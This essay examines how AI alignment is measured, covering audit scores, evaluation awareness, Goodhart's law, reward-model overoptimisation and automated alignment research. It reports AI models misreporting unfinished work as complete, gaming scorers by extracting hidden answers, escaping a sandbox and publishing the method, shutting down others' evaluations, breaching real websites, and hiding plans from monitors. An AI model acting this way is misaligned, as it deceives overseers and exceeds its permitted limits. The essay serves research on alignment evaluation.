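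These results can't be joined into a single trend line, because the number of scenarios has grown more than fivefold and the judge has changed every time. The scale has also changed. Anthropic scored Opus 4 from 1 to 10, converted the Opus 4.1 results to a scale from 0 to 1, reported Sonnet 4.5 in percentages, and had returned to a 10-point scale by April 2026. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic warned that the absolute values depended on its "largely-arbitrary" choice of scenarios, but said that differences between models should still be informative. Each new card therefore includes older models tested in the same way. Comparisons within a card are reasonably fair, but multiplying the improvements from different cards would give a meaningless number.

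The percentages are not directly comparable, because the 25% for Opus 4.1 is based on the number of transcripts that scored above 5, while the figures for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 compare average scores. A percentage also depends on where the scale starts. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, the charts show a score of about 1.38 for misbehaviour on an isolated computer, against 1.84 for the best earlier model, a fall of 25%. But if the lowest possible score is 1, the part above the minimum fell from 0.84 to 0.38, or by 55%. Scores this close to the minimum also leave later models little room to show improvement.

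A model's score also depends on which model investigates it. Anthropic found Mythos Preview far better than earlier models at drawing out concerning behaviour, so replacing an old investigator with a new one can make the same model look worse. In the April audit, Mythos Preview investigated and judged itself, which could have biased the result, so Anthropic repeated the audit with a version of Opus 4.6 in both roles. There was no measure on which Mythos Preview did significantly worse than an older model under one investigator and significantly better under the other. This makes it unlikely that Mythos Preview biased the result in its own favour, although two Claude models could still miss the same problems.

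Some of the newer scenarios continue real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview behaved recklessly. A new model that was just as reckless, but in different situations, would look safer in these scenarios. Anthropic doubts that this made much difference in April, but it could matter more if the company keeps collecting scenarios from its older models' mistakes.

### Comparisons with other developers

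In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 was often at least as well aligned as Anthropic's best public models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse, including planning terrorist attacks. The results for the smaller o4-mini show how much a summary can depend on which tests it covers. Bowman and colleagues judged it at least as good as Claude overall, but on the audit they listed it with the GPT models that did worse on many measures.

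Anthropic then released Petri, an open-source version of its audit that works on any company's models. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 narrowly beat GPT-5 on the first 111 scenarios, but called the evaluation "very provisional". In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reported that a preview of that model consistently performed best, with only other Claude models close to it, but Leike considered GPT-5.2 about as well aligned as Opus 4.5. An early version of Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top in April 2026, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 behaved better than other developers' models.

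Anthropic designed and ran these tests, but it used judges from three companies, which reduces the risk that the judging favoured Claude. A more serious problem is that Claude models recognised tests more often than their rivals did, which may explain part of their lead. The tests also covered the models alone, without the extra instructions and filters added in products such as ChatGPT.

### Overselling on work that is hard to check

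In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a much less flattering account of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He describes models that exaggerate what they have done, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations, it often skipped substantial parts of the work without saying so. If he then asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

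On very difficult tasks that ran for a long time without supervision, the models quite often cheated without making this clear. Greenblatt tried using another copy of the model as a reviewer, which helped in simple cases, but some write-ups convinced the reviewer that the model had achieved something it hadn't. Occasionally this happened even when he told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. He says he would call a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest".

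Anthropic's own results for the same model were very different. The Mythos Preview card reports that Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum for honesty on a set of more than 100 coding tasks. Both accounts can be accurate, because Greenblatt gives models large, vaguely specified projects whose results nobody can easily check, and he says the problems mostly appear there. It is much easier for a judge to tell whether a model has misreported a program's output than whether a research project was thorough.

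Greenblatt suggests that the system cards differ from his experience partly because he uses the models in unusual ways, and partly because Anthropic has overfitted to its metrics and to its own use of Claude. It may have fixed the faults that appeared in its own tests and use but left similar ones elsewhere. He doesn't think this explains the whole gap, and suspects that commercial incentives to understate problems may account for some of the rest.

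Anthropic had already addressed the charge of overfitting in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, which claims that Goodhart's law posed little significant risk to its assessment. Anthropic also says that the tests in the Mythos Preview card, apart from the review of training itself, did not reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs from training. The separation was incomplete for Opus 4, where Anthropic used a small number of prompts from the audit in training, although it added new scenarios on the same problems as a precaution. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks separate prompts are not enough, because a company is likely to manage whatever it knows it will measure.

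Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it will be almost gone. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is much less likely than earlier models to leave flawed code unreported, which supports his forecast so far. But he thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where human experts disagree about the answer. Alignment research includes many such tasks, so good audit scores are weak evidence for Leike's hope that a model can take over that research.

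### Models that notice the test

The audit results would also be misleading if models behaved well only because they recognised the audit. Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion about the situation, or refused because of it, in about 13% of audit transcripts, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also found the model much better than earlier ones at recognising tests.

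Anthropic has tried to measure how much evaluation awareness affects the scores. For Sonnet 4.5, it filtered out obviously unrealistic messages from the investigator, which reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and raised misaligned behaviour by about 5%. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals that it was in a test, Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse, but still better than its predecessors. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the same technique made Opus 4.6 modestly more willing to help with misuse. These experiments support Leike's estimate that evaluation awareness has had a fairly minor effect on the scores.

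Counting only what a model writes may miss some cases where it suspects it is being tested. Researchers examined the internal workings of Mythos Preview and found signs in about 29% of transcripts that it had considered whether it was in a test without writing this down. Anthropic had not used this method on earlier models, so nobody can tell whether 29% is an increase.

Suppose an audit of 1,000 sessions finds misbehaviour in ten. The model suspects a test in 290 of the 1,000 and behaves perfectly in those. All ten failures therefore come from the other 710 sessions, a rate of 1.4%. If the model would have failed equally often in the 290 had it not suspected a test, the true rate is 1.4% instead of 1%. That difference would not cancel out an improvement of more than 50%.

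The calculation assumes that the 290 sessions are no more dangerous than the rest. Many of Mythos Preview's clearest suspicions that it was being tested arose in the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which a more powerful AI has stolen it from Anthropic. If a model would do serious harm only in situations like these and recognises them as tests, the audit could miss the problem. Mowshowitz similarly argues that evaluation awareness undermines the tests much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. Leike's estimate is therefore a better guide to average behaviour than to worst-case behaviour.

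### Whether the hard part has begun

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written in late 2025, Hubinger accepts that the models are fairly well aligned. If he had to choose, he would probably pick the ideal values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical human. But he thinks the models' good behaviour so far doesn't settle how hard alignment is. It may be about as hard as building a steam engine if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect. It could also be as hard as the Apollo programme, and he thinks there has been little evidence against that.

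At the beginning of 2024 he named three ways in which training might produce misaligned models, and estimated how likely each was to be a catastrophic problem:

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Experience by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training alone | 5–10% | Hasn't appeared; he now says 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out misaligned personas | 10–15% | Has appeared, in forms that are easy to detect |
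| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Has hardly been tested |

He worries most about long tasks. A model that learns to run a business for months will do better if it acquires money and influence and avoids being shut down. If it develops goals of its own, it also has a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes those goals. The misaligned models that researchers have caught so far often wrote their plans where people could read them. An audit that catches such models may miss one that hides its intentions.

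Hubinger also argues that present models are easy to oversee, because people can still understand what the models do by reading the transcripts. Barak disagrees in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, where he says models have arguably passed the point where human supervision alone could keep them safe, and that alignment has continued to improve anyway. Companies can use models to monitor other models because there has been little sign of scheming or collusion between them. If Barak is right, part of the problem that Hubinger expects has already begun, and the results are encouraging. But Barak warns that if models started to scheme, it would be hard even to measure their alignment, so his optimism depends on a trend that an audit might not be able to confirm.

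### Failures per task and failures in total

An audit score describes how a model behaves in a typical test session. The harm it causes also depends on how much work people give it:

expected failures = failures per task × number of tasks

If a new model fails a tenth as often as its predecessor, but people trust it with a hundred times as many high-stakes tasks, there will be ten times as many failures.

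The total number of failures falls only if the failure rate falls faster than the use of the models grows. If a company releases a model every six months and each one fails half as often as the last, the rate falls to a quarter in a year. If the number of high-stakes tasks doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that year, so the number of failures doubles. Barak illustrates the same worry about alignment and rising stakes with a graph he drew without data, which is why he calls his graphs fake.

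In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic explains how its best-aligned model could also be its riskiest by comparing it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to much more dangerous places. It adds that a more capable model often solves problems in ways users find hard to follow, which makes casual checks less reliable.

The card also includes failure rates from Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, which found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. In a million responses, that could mean up to 100 attempts and up to two dishonest acts. Because these rates come from real work, they are a better basis for estimating total failures than a score from scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, but they include only what the monitoring caught.

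### Whether the scores gave warning

The first test of the scores came inside Anthropic, before the release of Mythos Preview. Staff recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. During one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from an isolated computer. The model escaped, then published details of its method on public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation on the server, including other people's. In a few cases, it broke a rule and tried to hide this.

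Anthropic had checked the model for 24 hours before letting its staff use it as an agent. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The company later admitted that it had not known how much risk these early versions posed. It had struggled in its audits to imitate long sessions on computers with network access, where the worst incidents happened. All versions seemed less risky than Opus 4.6 in every test of the model's inclinations. That may have been correct, but the scores did not show how serious the rare failures would be.

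A similar gap appeared on a larger scale in July. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Anthropic then reviewed its own past evaluations. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that in three cases they hacked real websites. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the models included Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and that the faulty tests dated back to April. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 better aligned than nearly all its earlier models.

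Three breaches in 141,006 cases is about one in 47,000. At that rate per session, an audit of 2,300 sessions would have about a 5% chance of including at least one breach. Auditors improve their chances by choosing provocative scenarios, but they can't use a simulated website to show that a model has attacked a real one. People were also partly to blame because they had set up the tests badly, and even a perfect alignment score would not have revealed that a test computer had an open connection to the internet.

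More specific evidence did give some warning. In April Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, looking for shortcuts to its assigned tasks, had tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of its training episodes and had succeeded in about 0.01%. The Opus 4.8 card mentioned the model's tendency to reason about how its work would be graded. In June METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating to uncover information about hidden tests. These reports pointed to behavior like the Hugging Face break-in far more directly than any average score did, although none predicted an attack on another company.

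Anthropic raised its risk rating only after the breaches. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) rated the risk of harmful autonomous actions by Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible". The rating was still "very low" for Opus 5 in July 2026, though *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz's review of the model's card, quotes the company as adding that the risk was higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report, and this rating also applied to Opus 5.5. The risk rating had worsened since Opus 4, even though the audit scores had improved greatly.

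Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating but not with how Anthropic defines the danger. The company concentrates on models that do harm on purpose, and lists eight ways this could happen. In the OpenAI incident, he mostly saw harm that was incidental to the pursuit of another goal. A model can do a lot of such harm without the hidden, persistent goals that a list like Anthropic's is meant to rule out.

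In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This time the tests gave a useful warning, because they covered the kind of behaviour that had caused trouble in July and OpenAI acted on the result before release.

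## What happens when a measure of alignment is optimised

A test that can stop a release, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra, gives developers a strong reason to build models that pass it. Some ways of passing raise the score without making the model safer, and Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic has already overfitted to its own metrics. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem, now known as Goodhart's law, in 1975 while writing about monetary policy.

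### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimising a proxy (what people measure) breaks its statistical link with the goal (what they want). It describes four forms of the effect, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when people use an inexact measure to select the best option. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best audit score. That version is probably better than average, but it was probably also lucky, so it will tend to score lower on the next audit. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable because any inexact measure produces it.

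Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary answers, longer ones are often more helpful, so a scoring model may learn to reward length. A language model heavily optimised for that score could then write extremely long, useless answers. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

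In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure by doing something that has no effect on the goal. For example, honest models may admit uncertainty more often than dishonest ones, but a developer who trains a model to add "I could be wrong" to every answer will raise its score on an honesty measure that counts such admissions without making the model more honest.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. A model can protect its own aims by behaving well whenever it suspects a test, and banks have found ways to look safe on the risk figures that regulators check. Sometimes the incentive itself creates the problem, as in the possibly untrue story that people in colonial India began to breed cobras because the British authorities paid for dead ones. Similarly, a model rewarded for passing tests during reinforcement learning may learn to look for any way of passing them.

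*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of this list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to have been about the regressional form. The categories still help in choosing a remedy, since repeating an audit will expose a lucky result but not a model that recognises audits.

### How much of a high score is real

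If a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves, it is possible to calculate how much of a high score to believe. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula. When quality and error both average zero, it becomes:

expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

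If quality and error are equally variable, a candidate scoring 3 has an expected quality of 3 × ½ = 1.5, and the other 1.5 points are luck. If the test's errors were typically half as large, the expected quality would be 2.4.

A developer who uses the less precise test to pick the best of 100 such candidates will typically get one with a score of about 3.5 and a quality of about 1.8. With a perfect test, the quality would be about 2.5. The imperfect test still helps a great deal. As long as the errors behave like this, a candidate with a higher score always has a higher expected quality, so optimising harder widens the gap between score and quality but does not lower the expected quality.

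The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve implies. Suppose quality still follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and a scorer is exactly right 99% of the time. In the remaining 1% of cases, it overrates the candidate by at least one point, and the chance that it overrates by more than t points is 1 in t². The error is therefore more than two points in a quarter of those cases and more than ten points in 1 in 100 of them.

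| Score | Expected quality if error follows a bell curve | Expected quality if error is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.3 |

A score of 3 is more trustworthy than before, because this scorer is usually right. But only one candidate in 3.5 million has a quality above 5, while the scorer errs by more than 5 points once in 2,500 cases, so almost every candidate with a score of 5 got it through an error. As the score rises further, optimisation selects for the scorer's errors instead of quality, and the expected quality falls back towards zero, the average for a candidate picked at random.

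*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* turns this into advice to optimise cautiously if the gap is heavy-tailed and as hard as you like if it is light-tailed.

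AI developers usually try to limit the damage by keeping the trained model close to the original. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if both models give each answer with the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this protection can fail completely. In the example above, the scorer overrates an answer by more than a million points about once in 100 trillion answers. If training makes such answers appear once in a thousand, the average score rises by at least a thousand points. Yet the KL divergence is only about 0.02, an eighth of what it would be if the model wrote two answers each time and gave the better one. The model behaves as before 99.9% of the time, so it is no better despite its much higher score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic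 Goodhart.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also examined real reward models, the scoring models that developers use in training, and found errors consistent with light tails. Heavy tails are common in other fields, though, so future sources of reward may have them. The paper proves that limiting the KL divergence leads to good outcomes when errors are light-tailed, but the proof also assumes that the error is independent of quality. A model that deceives its judge breaks this assumption, because the score is most wrong when the behaviour is worst.

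### Over-optimising a reward model

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far a reward model could be optimised against before its scores became unreliable. Developers train a reward model on human choices between pairs of answers, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Paying people to check the results at every stage would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which were used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

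The researchers then optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score, R:

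Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

In both, α describes how fast quality improves at the start, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
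|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 3.6 | 1.02 |

On this curve, choosing from 60,000 answers gives slightly worse results than choosing from 100, even though the proxy score rises steadily. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n curve on experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The fall in quality also shows that luck in selection can't be the whole explanation, since with bell-curve errors a higher score always means higher expected quality.

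Larger proxies and more data both improved the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning worked much like stopping early. It didn't produce better answers at any given KL divergence, though the researchers warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

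These were GPT-3-era models, and later work has extended the results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in some newer training methods, even though they learn directly from people's choices and have no separate reward model to over-optimise. It also found that the curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

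Gao and colleagues hadn't found a clean rule for how the amount of data affects the turning point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, the gain in true quality grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Developers should therefore raise the limit K only as fast as log M. A lower limit gives up possible gains, and a higher one risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so K can double, but the achievable gain rises by only about 41%. The rule fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues also cite work in which combining several reward models, or scoring cautiously when uncertain, reduced the damage from over-optimisation.

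All these studies used a language model in place of human judgement. They show what happens when one model exploits another's mistakes, but not what happens when the gold standard itself is wrong. Developers would also need a gold standard to detect the point at which quality starts to fall, because the proxy score doesn't show it. If they had one, they could train on it directly.

### Automated researchers and the performance gap

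The models in these experiments could exploit a scorer only through the answers they wrote. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme tried something closer to the future Leike hopes for by giving AI agents an alignment measure to improve with any research method they could think of. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) used an agent to reduce failures such as flattery and political bias. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reported on agents that tried to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between weak supervision and correct answers that a training method closes.

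A model with 4 billion parameters had to learn which of two chat replies was better from the unreliable judgements of a weaker model with half a billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 97%. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000.

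The agents had advantages that make the comparison less lopsided than it looks. They worked a combined 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112. They could also invent new methods and submit results for scoring as often as they liked. Even so, their progress was striking, and several of their ideas worked in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted any of them:

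- In the maths tasks, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one.
- In the coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. One also grouped the programs by which model had written them and worked out which groups were usually correct.
- Agents trained the same method repeatedly with different random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
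- Agents extracted hidden answers from the scoring service. They changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and watched whether the PGR went up or down. They did this for the five questions they were least sure of.

Picking lucky results can distort a PGR badly, though it is less blatant than stealing answers. Suppose 100 equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 75%, answer 1,000 test questions and make independent errors. The luckiest will get about 78.4% right. If weak supervision gives 60% accuracy and training on correct answers gives 80%, the true PGR is 75%, but the luckiest model appears to reach 92% because the 3.4-point error is divided by a gap of only 20 points.

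Wen and colleagues had already removed the correct answers from the agents' computers. They patched the weaknesses they discovered, but the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and kept cheating. The researchers therefore used the chat task, which was the hardest to cheat on, for the main competition, and kept the maths and coding tasks to test whether the resulting methods worked elsewhere.

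Those tests gave mixed results. The best method worked on both maths and coding, while another worked on maths but failed on coding. A third had reached a PGR of 78% in the competition, but when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't get enough useful information from the larger model, so a better attempt might succeed. But the 97% was measured on one dataset with one pair of small models, and it is probably somewhat too high because the agents could check their test score without limit.

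### Ten failures with public benchmarks

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was better protected against gaming. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten types of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and power seeking. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each type for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each attempt got about 30 minutes on one chip.

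For each failure, the agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks. The researchers calculated the share of the "safety gap" that a method closed on each benchmark. This share is like a PGR, but the gap runs from the untrained model's score to a perfect one. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one benchmark got zero overall. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, and sycophancy was the hardest.

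The agents never saw any benchmark's questions, and the researchers hid one further benchmark for each failure from them entirely. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers used these results to choose one method for further testing. That method also did better in almost all the open-ended audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The audits are cleaner evidence than the hidden benchmarks because nobody had used them to choose a method.

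A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged performance on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. The check still allowed drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points, because it had too few questions to distinguish smaller drops from chance. The chosen models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

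The comparison with humans also needs care. Twenty-eight safety researchers, each with a published paper on the failure in question, spent up to eight hours on a written proposal. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals, while the agents' figure is an average over the best method from each search. When the best automated method is compared with the best human idea, it did only 20% better. The humans couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people could choose the benchmarks, let agents find promising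 methods, and then refine those methods.

A monitoring model checked the agents' records afterwards and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But the monitor relied partly on agents writing down their intentions, which a model trying harder to avoid detection might not do.

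Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents optimise a single benchmark. A team working on prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in a document, closed 71% of the gap on its one benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, its method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. Three teams that each optimised one jailbreak benchmark made large gains on it, but on average almost none on benchmarks they hadn't seen. Many of the highest-scoring methods made the model refuse harmless requests too.

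Even with several benchmarks, higher scores brought smaller and smaller benefits. The researchers audited methods from different places in the final ranking for two failures. In this table, a lower audit score is safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Tenth percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
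| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A mid-ranked method delivered nearly all the benefit. For deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the mid-ranked one, and the bottom-ranked method did worse than no training. This resembles the flattening that Gao and colleagues saw before quality began to fall, but four methods per failure are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit itself, the same kind of test the main study had used as its independent check. The result shows that a weaker model can quickly raise a stronger one's audit score, but it is much weaker evidence that the trained version would behave almost as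 well as the released one in use.

### Faster research and narrower research

An optimistic reading of these studies is that a good measure lets people automate part of alignment research now. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is shifting from finding and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike lists areas where researchers can already measure progress. PGR measures progress on several problems of weak supervision, and automated attacks can test control methods, which aim to stop a misaligned model from doing harm. For other areas, he suggests writing a detailed marking scheme, optimising against it, and refining it until it is hard to cheat.

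The pessimistic reading is that people will choose what to work on according to the measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. They expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

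*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which leaving some human preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic once the AI uses resources as efficiently as possible, because it can take resources from anything the goal omits. Research budgets are also limited, and work on problems without a score is the easiest to cut.

Which reading is right depends on what happens to the people whose work the agents take over. Suppose two equal teams each have five years of work left, one on problems with good measures and one on problems without. Agents finish the first team's work in a month. If the first team then joins the second, the second team's work might take about two and a half years. If the first team instead looks for more problems with good measures, the second team's work still takes five years. If funders see how quickly the first team produced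 results and move the second team to similar work, nobody finishes the second team's original work. An index that covered only the problems with good measures would rise equally fast in all three cases.

Wen and colleagues want the first outcome. They hope automation will free researchers for vaguer and riskier questions, which need human judgement most. In their study, when all nine agents started without assigned directions, they soon settled on a few approaches and made slower progress than agents with different starting points. In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same published technique, but starting from human ideas didn't improve the results, so a narrow search isn't always worse.

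### Defences and their limits

The most common defence is a held-out test, which plays no part in the optimisation. If its errors are independent of the first test's, the candidate that scored 3 will score 1.5 on average, its expected quality, on the held-out test. The difference between the two scores is a rough estimate of how much of the first was luck.

A held-out test becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time developers change something in response to the result, they optimise against the test a little, and after enough rounds it becomes part of the target. This happened in the April study, where Wen and colleagues say the test set had in effect become a validation set. Held-out data can also share the weakness that the optimiser is exploiting. Some of the agents' tricks in maths and coding worked equally well on harder questions that the researchers had set aside, because both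 sets contained the same accidental patterns. Only an entirely different dataset would have exposed these tricks.

Using several measures helps for a similar reason. If four tests have independent errors, each as variable as quality itself, a candidate with an average score of 3 has an expected quality of 2.4, instead of 1.5 with a single test. But if all the tests share half of the error variance, the expected quality is only about 1.8, and adding more tests cannot raise it above 2. Alignment tests often share errors, for instance when the same language model judges all of them. An audit that uses a judge from another company may therefore add more information than ten more scenarios with the same judge.

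Another defence is to keep a warning signal, such as a model's written reasoning, out of training so that it remains useful as evidence. If developers punished a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, it might stop cheating, or it might only stop writing its plans down. Anthropic notes that Claude's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its written reasoning, and considers it critical that future models remain as easy to monitor.

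A signal is useful only if people act on it, and acting on it creates some optimisation pressure. Suppose a signal catches 90% of misaligned models and never raises a false alarm, and a developer retrains from scratch until a model passes. If 20% of the models its training produces are misaligned, only about 2% of those that pass will be. If 99% are misaligned, about 91% of those that pass will be, because the misaligned models that the signal misses far outnumber the aligned ones. A developer whose models keep failing should therefore look for the cause and change the training method, instead of retraining the same way until a model passes. It should also record every failed attempt, since a pass on the fiftieth try is much weaker evidence of alignment than a pass on the first.

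Developers can also optimise less. The experiments on reward models suggest stopping while a held-out measure is still improving, and the August audits suggest that the last points gained on a benchmark may be worth very little. Competition makes this hard, because a company that stops early will publish a lower score than a rival that doesn't.

### When people adopt the number as their goal

These defences assume that someone still cares about the difference between the measure and the goal. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people can lose that concern, a process he calls value capture. People start with values that are rich and hard to put into words. They then enter a setting that offers a simplified version, usually a number, and begin to make decisions by that instead. Someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count even when the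 extra walking hurts their knees.

Value capture differs from gaming. An employee who manipulates a target knows that it differs from the real purpose. Someone who has undergone value capture sees a better number as success, so they have no reason to look for a difference. An AI safety researcher might join a company to prevent a catastrophe and, after two years of working to lower its misalignment score, feel that lowering the score is the purpose of the job. Even if no one had manipulated the score, the researcher would have stopped asking which dangers it leaves out.

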